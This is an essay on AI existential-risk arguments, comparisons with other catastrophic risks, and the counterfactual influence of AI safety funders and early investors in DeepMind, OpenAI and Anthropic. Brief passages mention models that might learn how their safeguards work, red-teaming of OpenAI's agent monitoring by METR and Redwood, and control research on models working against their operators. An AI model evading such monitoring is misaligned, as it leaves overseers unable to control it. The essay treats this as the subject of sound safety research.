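NASA built a spacecraft to practise deflecting an asteroid, although it knew of none on course to hit the Earth. If AI researchers can practise preventing a disaster in the same way, they don't need to agree on how likely it is before they start.

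Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks the danger they are preparing for is an illusion. His article *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* appeared in the Journal of Cyber Policy in late 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. An earlier version of the article, summarised in the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), attributes the fear of extinction to three connected mistakes: people assume that a machine can have general intelligence, credit it with human motives such as self-preservation, and suppose that superior intelligence would give it almost unlimited power over the physical world.

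Mueller told Georgia Tech that computer scientists "often aren't good judges" of what a technology will do to society. He would leave regulation to people who know each field. In *AI Existential Threat Debunked*, Malone gives the examples of doctors for medical AI and lawyers for copyright.

His point about power is the strongest of the three and is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. His point about motives is weaker, because an AI system that pursues a goal can do harm without wanting anything in the human sense. Rules for each profession would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either, since it had nothing to do with medicine or copyright.

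Academic papers on the other side also have weaknesses. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers to identify the unstated assumptions behind existential risk from AI. They say the literature treats AI as a potentially autonomous agent that might seize control of vital infrastructure, and they note that experts still disagree strongly about whether AI could escape human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement can show what political leaders will decide. The YR4 example supports early work on AI, because the astronomers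 did not wait for agreement before measuring.

Some precautions are useful on almost any view of AI, including incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for hospitals' computers. Others, such as a ban on publishing the files of powerful models, might help to contain a superintelligence but would also leave a few companies with more power. Whether governments should impose these now depends heavily on the probability of disaster.

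The precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should avoid actions with a significant chance of causing very serious harm, does not remove the need for that estimate. As Vredenburgh points out, its advice depends on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose each new model adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A regulator who looks at one model may find that risk acceptable, but 100 such models together carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent. Companies that assess their models one at a time have the same problem.

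### The climber and the chalk

All of this assumes that early safety work does no harm. *AI Safety*, a 2025 philosophy paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that such work might make an AI disaster worse.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher, but it will not stop her from falling in the end. It is kinder to refuse, because she will then break a few bones instead of dying. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

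1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

By a serious failure they mean an event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a first failure is h each year and the potential harm grows by one unit a year. The average wait for the failure is then 1/h years. If h is 10 per cent, the failure comes after 10 years and does 10 units of harm, on average. Safety work that cuts h to 5 per cent doubles both averages, to 20 years and 20 units.

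The result changes if safety keeps improving. If safety work halves the chance of failure every year, from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on, the chance that no failure ever happens is about 81 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "optimism" and give three reasons to doubt it. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. Each step towards near-perfect safety is harder and demands more precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without any. And even if AI helps with defence as well as attack, the balance between them will vary, so a brief lapse could be disastrous. These difficulties are real, but they don't prove that failure is certain. Aviation also depends on fallible people, and it has become much safer.

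Their argument also depends on the harm from failures continuing to grow. If a failure today could already kill everyone, a later one would kill no more people, so delaying it would be a gain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that there may be fates worse than extinction, such as permanent enslavement. For someone like Tallinn, who fears extinction within a few years, failures are already close to being that deadly, and letting them happen early no longer does much good.

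Another weakness is that the argument covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give a counterexample in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much worse, because the terrorist now hits the town first, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They reply that the future of AI is less certain than this, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one.

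That reply raises a moral problem. In a response to a related paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Vredenburgh considers a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will build support for a ban. The regulator would be using the victims merely as a means to protect others. The accident would also have to be large enough to change policy but too small to cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody knows how to arrange that.

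Some evidence supports the claim that safety work leads to more powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no stake in the climber argument, say that alignment training was instrumental in turning language models into commercial products. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes a similar "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough to deploy but still carries more risk than society would accept. The paper proposes licences that would let a regulator block such a system.

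The claim is not true of every safety measure. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a post about *AI Safety*, objected that many people worried about extinction want to pause or stop AI development. Unlike chalk, a pause keeps the climber where she is. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support. They also make an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but let her catch herself when she falls.

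The argument therefore fails as a case against all safety work, but it helps distinguish between kinds of safety work. A better filter on a chatbot may increase the danger if the company uses it to justify releasing a stronger model. Limits on what a model can access are less likely to have this effect. The same filter is much safer under a rule that stops the company from releasing stronger models.

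### Four dangers compared

Asteroids, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI all have parts that engineers can work on. They differ in how much is left over.

| Danger | What engineers can do | What engineering can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Find the asteroid, calculate its path, push it | Who pays, and who bears the risk if the push is too weak |
| Engineered pandemic | Screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks, make vaccines | Whether every supplier screens, and whether someone wants to start one |
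| Nuclear war | Prevent accidental explosions and false alarms | Whether leaders decide to fire |
| AI | Test models, monitor them, limit what they can reach | How fast rivals build, and who uses the result |

Asteroid deflection is the clearest case. In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that circles a larger one. The impact shortened its orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the smallest change that would count as a success. Rock thrown backwards by the collision gave the asteroid an extra push several times as large as the push from the spacecraft alone. Engineers could not have predicted the size of that extra push accurately without a test.

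DART did not show that anyone could stop an asteroid large enough to cause extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres across would have about 250,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same push would change its speed by only about 1/250,000 as much. Astronomers would need to find it very early, and engineers would need a far more powerful method. But they can calculate how much more powerful it must be, and their biggest advantage is that the asteroid will not respond to the defence. A danger can therefore be an engineering problem even if nobody designed it.

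Someone trying to cause an engineered pandemic needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and each requirement gives defenders a chance to intervene. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. SecureDNA, one of the groups in Tallinn's 2025 grant round, works on DNA screening. Building the screening software is an engineering task, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't use it, so governments have to make screening compulsory. Vaccines and clean indoor air help whether the germ came from an attacker, an accident or nature.

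Engineers have done a lot to prevent accidental nuclear explosions. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Designers then developed components that isolate the detonators from stray electricity and others that fail harmlessly in a fire. Warning systems need similar care. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American screens show incoming Soviet missiles, and officers had to work out that there was no attack.

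Leaders could still start a war even if bombs were perfectly reliable and warning systems were perfect. States have reduced that danger through treaties, inspections and deterrence. Inspectors have a great advantage because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make in secret. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are public, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. The devices for checking how AI chips are used, which Tallinn's fund supported in 2024, are an attempt to create a bottleneck. They would be most useful for the largest training runs, which need enormous numbers of chips, and least useful against someone running a model that is already public.

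AI combines the difficulties of the other cases. Companies and states compete to build it, as states did with nuclear weapons, and criminals can misuse it, as they could a virus. A capable model might also learn how its safeguards work. Computer security engineers are used to opponents who study their defences, and they usually prepare by attacking those defences themselves, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's monitoring system. Such an exercise can find only the weaknesses the team can think of, which is a serious limit if the model is more capable than the team.

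## How can a founder's influence be measured?

Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna, pays for much of Redwood Research's work. In 2026, Redwood helped find weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Anyone can look up the grants, but it is harder to say whether someone else would have found the weaknesses, and nobody can say how much finding them lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

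People who argue about founders' influence often mix up four things: the money founders spend, the work it produces, the decisions that work changes, and the resulting reduction in risk. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's former name) reported spending roughly $25 million on better benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for AI agents. Researchers produced the benchmarks, and the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. That is good evidence that people wanted the work, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on the results. The risk falls only if somebody does, for example by holding back a dangerous model.

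Nobody can observe a fall in existential risk. Suppose a donor's work cuts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next ten years from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 91 per cent with the donor's work and 90 per cent without it, so surviving the decade is almost no evidence of whether the work helped.

Donors aim at intermediate goals, such as a new law, and hope that these lower the risk. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was hard to know which goals would clearly help. For example, tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. A donor can therefore have a large influence on a law without knowing whether that influence was good.

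### What would have happened anyway?

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the donor. If a hypothetical donor pays for 40 projects, for example, the donor's impact is what happened with that funding minus what would have happened without it.

| Without the donor | Projects | Credit to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| The project happens anyway, at the same time | 10 | None |
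| The project happens two years later | 20 | 20 × 2 = 40 project-years of earlier work |
| The project never happens | 10 | 10 projects |

A simple count gives the donor 40 projects. The counterfactual credit is 10 projects plus 40 project-years of earlier work.

The value of starting earlier depends on when the work is needed. A two-year delay may not matter much if AI becomes dangerous in 30 years. But if it becomes dangerous in 18 months, a project that starts two years late is useless, so the donor gets full credit for the 20 delayed projects, which raises the total to 30. Someone who shares Tallinn's fear of extinction within a few years should therefore rate his early grants more highly than someone who doesn't.

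Donors who list every grant as an achievement and critics who treat every grant as influence are both using the simple count of 40. Weiss-Blatt's funding map measures money, so it can't show how many of the organisations on it would have existed without that funding.

The donor may deserve some credit even for the 10 projects that would have happened anyway, because whoever would have paid for them can now pay for something else. For this reason, *Important ideas for prioritizing ambitious funding* advises donors to consider how other funders will react to a grant.

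Counterfactual credit can also add up to more or less than the whole when donors share a project. Suppose two donors each pay half the cost. If the project needed both donors, each can truthfully claim all of it, so together they claim two projects. If either would have paid the full cost alone, neither made a difference, so together they claim none. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each donor adds over every order in which they could have joined. It gives each donor half a project in both cases. This is a sensible way to share praise, but a donor deciding whether to give still needs to know what will happen if they don't.

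A project can have a long chain of backers. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya recounts that someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He began AI safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, joined MATS, a research training programme, and then founded Apollo Research. Open Philanthropy supported both. Each of these backers can count Apollo's work inside OpenAI as their own success.

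### The 37 projects of 2015

Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute led to one of the few public attempts to estimate what would have happened without a grant. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) covers the first year and a half of the 37 funded projects. The update is not an independent evaluation, because Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 of its own to the funding, one of the two staff members whose judgements are reported had helped run the grant round, and the institute's staff read the update before publication.

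The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers resulting from the round and 87 workshops that the grantees had organised or taken part in. Open Philanthropy's staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. They judged nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the round. But they suspected that eight projects by people or groups in the effective altruism movement, and at least some of the six on policy and strategy, would have gone ahead anyway. They had low confidence in many of these judgements because they had not studied the projects in depth.

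Open Philanthropy could be more specific about the effect of its own money. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Judging by the first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Its contribution works out at about $150,000 for each additional project, although the institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants.

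Dario Amodei's advice may have mattered as much as some of the money. He was then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, and he sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals. Ten reached the second round and four received grants. Open Philanthropy believed these four would probably have dropped out early without him.

The experience also left the staff more worried that researchers might describe their existing work as AI safety to get a grant. A donor who funds such work can point to real papers and still have almost no counterfactual impact.

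Some effects came too late for a review in 2017. AI Impacts, one of the 37 projects, received $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected the money to help pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. The group later ran the large survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites. Musk can claim some credit for the survey, but so can the Future of Humanity Institute, which gave AI Impacts $8,700 in 2015, and the funders who kept the group going afterwards.

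Other projects have had less visible influence. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* includes a proposal to use fault trees to map the ways people might build superintelligence. More than ten years later, AI companies still mostly rely on simpler tools.

Papers are easy to count, but the totals include work that governments, universities and companies paid for. The totals are also a poor guide to whether people stay in the field. Of the 20,690 AI safety and AI ethics authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection of papers, only 4,564, or 22 per cent, had written more than one of the papers. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship rather than citations, partly because citations are a noisy measure of how researchers receive a piece of work. A paper can also be cited hundreds of times without changing how any company trains a model.

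### Small grants, two years on

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, including some from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund, and makes small grants, many to individuals. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked 23 of these grants at least two years after the fund made them, mainly by searching the web and two online forums, but left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest.

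| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Between 48 and 74 per cent of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, depending on how many of the six in the last row succeeded. Sempere first took the lack of information as a bad sign, but then followed up and found that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

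The best-documented success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His nine videos in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so Sempere gave the fund only part of the credit. Nobody knows how many viewers became researchers or donors, which matters more than the number of views.

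Most of the grants' effects were hard to measure because nobody could reliably tell what would have happened without the money. A community centre in Moscow was a partial exception, because its organiser said that a $50,000 grant had kept it open until 2020. He was in a good position to know, but he also had a reason to please its funders.

Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private, since a harsh or mistaken public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Open Philanthropy did not name most of the 37 projects for a similar reason. As a result, outsiders mostly hear about successes by name and failures only as numbers in a table.

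### What researchers say brought them in

Donors spend a lot on recruiting and training people for AI safety, and surveys are the main evidence on whether this works. Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people in 2020, mostly people whom its staff and advisers expected to have especially valuable careers. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that when respondents named the few things that had helped them most, about 40 per cent of the credit went to organisations, 30 per cent to conversations with particular people, 15 per cent to books and other writings, and 10 per cent to local groups and discussion platforms. Before the survey, the staff had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered more than 100 times as much as the rest, but the answers suggested that influence was spread much more evenly.

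In a similar survey in 2023, 60 per cent of respondents listed a programme or organisation funded by Asya's team at Open Philanthropy among their top four influences. The survey did not suggest any answers to this question. University groups were the most common answer, listed by 25 per cent of 329 respondents, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent. Eleven per cent listed Yudkowsky's writings, which had also persuaded Tallinn.

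These answers are good evidence that the programmes reached the right people, but weaker evidence of counterfactual impact, because a student who credits a university group might have found the same ideas online a year later. One grant-maker whom Asya quotes would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but became useful much faster because of a grant and a fellowship. This case is like the 20 projects, out of the 40 in the example, that would have started late.

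The choice of respondents makes the results look better too. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey mainly covers success stories. It missed people whom the same groups had put off completely, and people who started on this path but later left. Respondents may also have wanted to be generous to an organisation that could fund their next project.

Here too, a funder can count one result more than once. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder. If 80,000 Hours sends a student to a training programme and the student then joins a research group, Coefficient may have funded all three organisations and could mention the same career in three success stories.

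People in the field disagree about which career changes count as successes. The survey respondents included employees of AI companies, but one commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* hoped that recent recruitment would not lead many more people to work at such companies.

### After the FTX money disappeared

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed a large donor for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work it funded, so the collapse is a rough natural experiment. Work that depended on the money should have shrunk unless someone else replaced the money.

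Some people had to stop their work when they lost FTX funding. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, dropped out when his fell through, PYMNTS (2023) reported, citing Reuters. The Long-Term Future Fund later estimated that it was about $450,000 a month short.

Other donors replaced part of the FTX money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees, including those who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It recommended a total of $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, separately from its grants to affected organisations. Tallinn's fund more than doubled its grants in 2023, partly through Lightspeed Grants. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists Lightspeed Grants among five new grant-making bodies that started in 2023 or soon after.

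When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to raise its standards and fund a smaller share of the proposals it considered. A grant that saved an FTX-funded project may therefore have left another project without funding, and that project would not appear on any list of FTX's former grantees.

The totals for later years are hard to interpret. Using records that Jacco compiled from several funders, one reader calculated that grants for existential risk and other long-term causes were 13 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2022. Jacco then added more funders and concluded that overall giving linked to effective altruism was not falling. Open Philanthropy's grants for AI had grown, while its grants for other long-term risks had stayed about the same. But another reader pointed out that several groups outside AI had shrunk, including ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after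 a global disaster, and the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. The totals don't show whether the loss of FTX money caused any of these declines.

ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the interest it created would probably have brought new money into AI safety anyway. The field survived the loss of one large donor when others were willing to give more, which doesn't show that it could have survived without Moskovitz and Tuna.

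Tallinn's money would be much easier to replace today. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, lists about $550 million of AI safety grants for 2025. Coefficient gave $400 million of this and Tallinn's fund gave $35 million, or about 6 per cent. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is nearly $1.8 billion, with less than 2 per cent coming from Tallinn's fund. His choices about what to fund might be harder to replace. His priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, and a group that the larger funders turn down may still depend on him.

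### Research that companies do without donors

A donor adds little by paying for research that AI companies would do themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models with human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Companies have a commercial reason to work on human feedback, since it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass them.

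Delaney and colleagues found three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect the companies' incentives to improve much:

- building small models that deceive people or misbehave in other ways, so that researchers can test remedies on them (one paper);
- designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave (two papers);
- preventing harm from AI systems that interact with one another (no papers).

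A donor's money probably had the most counterfactual impact in areas like these, if the research was worth doing. A count of papers can't measure the research's value. The last area was also a main topic of Critch and Krueger's ARCHES agenda.

The companies had published nothing in the period on how to control a model that may be working against its operators. Coefficient Giving credits Redwood, which it funds, with pioneering that subject, and by 2026 OpenAI had a monitoring system for Redwood to attack. This is one of the better examples of companies taking up work that donors funded. But Delaney and colleagues left control off their list of areas where incentives would stay weak, so they apparently expected the companies to work on it eventually. If they were right, the donors deserve credit for making that happen sooner.

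These figures are for 2024, and companies keep some of their safety research secret. A donor who relied on the figures now could easily fund work that a company had already done.

### Rewarding good predictions

Tallinn's fund tries to give more control over its money to people who can tell early which grants are good. In the S-process, Tallinn can do this informally by giving more weight to recommenders whose earlier judgements he thinks were sound. For the speculation grants that come before the main round, the fund uses a formula.

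Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* illustrates it with a speculator called Alice, who can direct $200,000 of Tallinn's money. She recommends $50,000 for an institute, which leaves her with $150,000. In the next round, the recommenders estimate how valuable that grant was, and the fund adds a reward to her budget:

reward = V × B / T

V is the value of Alice's grant, measured in dollars as good as the best dollar in the round. T is the total value of all speculation grants under review, and B is the amount Tallinn sets aside for rewards. In the example, V is $33,000 and B is three times T, so Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and ends up with $249,000, which she can direct but not keep. She would break even if each dollar of her grant were a third as good as the best dollar in the round.

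The recommenders estimate the grant's value within months, often before anyone knows how the project turned out, so Alice can do well by guessing what they will like. The formula is a good test of whether quick decisions agree with slower ones, but both could be wrong.

It could also encourage dangerous bets, as a commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of the scheme pointed out. Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 10 per cent chance of looking better than all the other speculation grants combined, and a 90 per cent chance of looking harmful. If Tallinn sets aside $3 million, the lucky result earns the speculator more than $1.5 million, so the average reward is over $150,000. If V can't go below zero, the speculator loses only the original $50,000 of budget in the unlucky case, however much harm the project does. The risk to the speculator's reputation offers some protection,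 but allowing negative values would be a more direct remedy.

Open Philanthropy's staff instead predict the main outcomes of the grants they approve and track the results. Whether a prediction is right depends on what happens, so the staff can't succeed just by guessing their colleagues' opinions. This works well for questions such as whether a group will publish a benchmark or a government will adopt it, but no event could show whether a grant had cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point.

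## Did the founders' money speed up the technology they fear?

An investment in an AI company can do more damage than a failed grant, which usually only wastes money, because the company may use the investment to build what the investor fears. Tallinn, Musk, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried each helped fund at least one of today's frontier AI companies. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) argues that Anthropic makes pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse while its share sale and the speed of its technology bring one closer.

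### Who paid at the start

DeepMind began in London in 2010. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised, and Thiel's fund invested about £1.4 million. Tallinn and Musk also invested early, and Tallinn joined the board. Google bought the company in 2014.

OpenAI's founders and backers announced $1 billion of pledges in December 2015, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations, including roughly $40 million from Musk. Open Philanthropy added a $30 million grant in 2017. Tallinn offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but ultimately put in no money, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

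Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case reached trial in 2026. Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. Musk had founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023. He merged it into SpaceX in early 2026, a few months before SpaceX raised $75 billion in its first public share sale.

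Anthropic is the company that depended most on worried founders. The table uses figures from the investment platform INDmoney.

| Date | Raised, in $ million | Reported value of company, in $ billion | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 124 | 0.55 | Tallinn, Moskovitz |
| April 2022 | 580 | 4 | Bankman-Fried, Tallinn |
| May 2023 | 450 | over 4 | Spark Capital, Google, Salesforce, Zoom |
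| Early 2024 | about 750 | 18.4 | Menlo Ventures |
| March 2025 | 3,500 | 61.5 | Lightspeed |

Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion after its first day of public trading on 19 November 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). That is about 2,300 times its 2021 valuation. The first investors gained less than that on each dollar because every later funding round created new shares.

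Forbes.kz credits Anthropic with making Tallinn a billionaire. An Estonian business paper put his assets at €15.5 billion on the day Anthropic listed, before trading began (Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026)). The September estimate, the first to include his Anthropic shares, was €10.3 billion. Both figures cover everything he owns, but the paper attributes the rise to the listing.

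### What the investors hoped to get

Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". By then he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from their partnership, which gave Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board.

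With Anthropic, there was also the hope that a more careful company would be among the leaders. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. Tallinn had mixed feelings even then. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation", because one more competitor might make everyone go faster.

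The last reason is that profits can pay for grants. The largest example is the Anthropic co-founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares. But profits do not always go to grants. Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic cost about $500 million, and the managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying its creditors.

The hope for a voice inside the company has the worst record of these hopes. DeepMind's early investors lost their say after about four years, when Google bought the company. At OpenAI, Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

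Tallinn argued for Anthropic's board to include Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser served until 2024. But the company did not sign the 2023 pause letter, which Tallinn's institute had organised. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said that Anthropic had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed and told Semafor that "Plan A failed".

Tallinn sounded no more hopeful about his influence in April 2026, when he spoke to Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold. He said that each stakeholder had less and less say as Anthropic grew. He had played no direct part in its decision to hold back Mythos, a very capable model, and he did not think he could make any of the companies do something it did not want to do. He now sees himself as someone who tries to "catalyze positive things".

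Richer and better connected investors seem to have no more influence. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the technology site The Information, describes investors who complain that Amodei ignores even experienced industry figures on serious threats to the company, such as its conflict with the Pentagon. The same report has a better example of influence from inside. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team there worried that the model might reach human-level general intelligence, and their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. But they were employees whom OpenAI needed, which gave them leverage that a minority shareholder doesn't have.

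### Would somebody else have paid?

The usual defence of these investments is that they made no difference to the speed of AI, because someone else would have paid. Let r be the chance that other investors would have funded the company at about the same time. If they would have, the founder has only taken their place, and the gain is D, the benefit of having a worried shareholder instead of an indifferent one. If they would not, the founder has brought a new company into being, with a benefit S from its careful behaviour and a cost A from the faster race. The expected effect is then

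r · D + (1 − r) · (S − A)

An investor who says that r is close to 1 escapes most of the blame for A but loses most of the credit for S. D remains, and it depends on the shareholder's influence and on what happens to the profits. Tallinn assumes a high r in his remark about displacing other money and a lower one when he worries about proliferation. Both can be reasonable if he was unsure of r, but an investor can't take full credit for a careful company while accepting no responsibility for an extra competitor.

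So how scarce was the money?

Funding for general machine intelligence was very scarce in 2010. Few people outside Yudkowsky's circle took the technology seriously as a business, and several of those who did were afraid of it. The value of r was probably lowest in this case. But the scarcity was brief. In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two students won an important image recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a year Google had bought their start-up. Without its first backers, DeepMind might have started two or three years later, or Hassabis and Legg might have gone to work for a large company.

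By 2015 the large technology companies were spending heavily on AI, but money for an independent nonprofit laboratory was hard to find. Musk's fame helped attract researchers and donors, and would have been harder to replace than his money. After he stopped giving, other donors covered the gap for a while, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI survived his departure but became much more commercial.

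The evidence for 2021 is mixed. Amodei had led work on GPT-3 and interest rates were low, so other investors had good reason to be interested. Cohere, a Canadian start-up that also trained language models, raised $40 million that year and $125 million in early 2022 from ordinary venture capital firms. The two accounts of how Tallinn came to invest also differ. According to Forbes.kz, Amodei was looking for investors, while Semafor reports that Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI.

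But worried founders led Anthropic's first two rounds, which together raised $704 million. Conventional investors did not lead a round until May 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how much money the technology could make. Amazon also began investing that year and has put in about $8 billion, according to Fortune (2026). I don't think the Cohere comparison suggests that venture firms would have matched the $580 million Anthropic raised in 2022. Without Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would probably still have existed but been smaller for its first two years, and its later investors might have had more say over how it was run.

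### Does one more company speed up the rest?

Tallinn's account of the race is awkward for him. He told Hsu that Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use the lead to make AI safer. The plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas move between the companies and none of them stays far ahead. A company that slows down alone now just drops out of the race. Musk funded OpenAI and xAI, and Tallinn funded Anthropic.

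Each of the new companies began partly because its founders did not trust an existing one. Musk feared what Google might do with DeepMind, and Amodei had doubts about OpenAI. The argument for a careful developer can therefore justify one new competitor after another, and each may be sincere. (Hassabis's plan might have failed anyway, since Google could have overruled him.)

A company can also speed up its rivals without releasing anything, and Anthropic may have done so. According to Tallinn, it could have launched its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited for safety reasons. Yet The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI had hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because its managers had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

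The founders' money may instead have slowed the technology, because skilled researchers and advanced chips are limited and a new company takes some of them from its rivals. When Amodei's group left, OpenAI lost several of the people who had built GPT-3. Splitting a team in two can slow both halves, at least until the extra competition draws in more money and people.

The founders' money is also tiny by current standards. Tallinn estimates that the world now spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. At that rate, the $124 million that Anthropic raised in 2021 would last about 65 minutes. Founders can't be paying for much of the race today, but this comparison is little help in judging the effect in 2021, when the same sum was enough to start a company.

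Both sides can cite Anthropic's position in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on an index that combines many tests of ability. The previous best was 169, by an OpenAI model. Epoch had earlier found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equals about four months of progress. On 17 November, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

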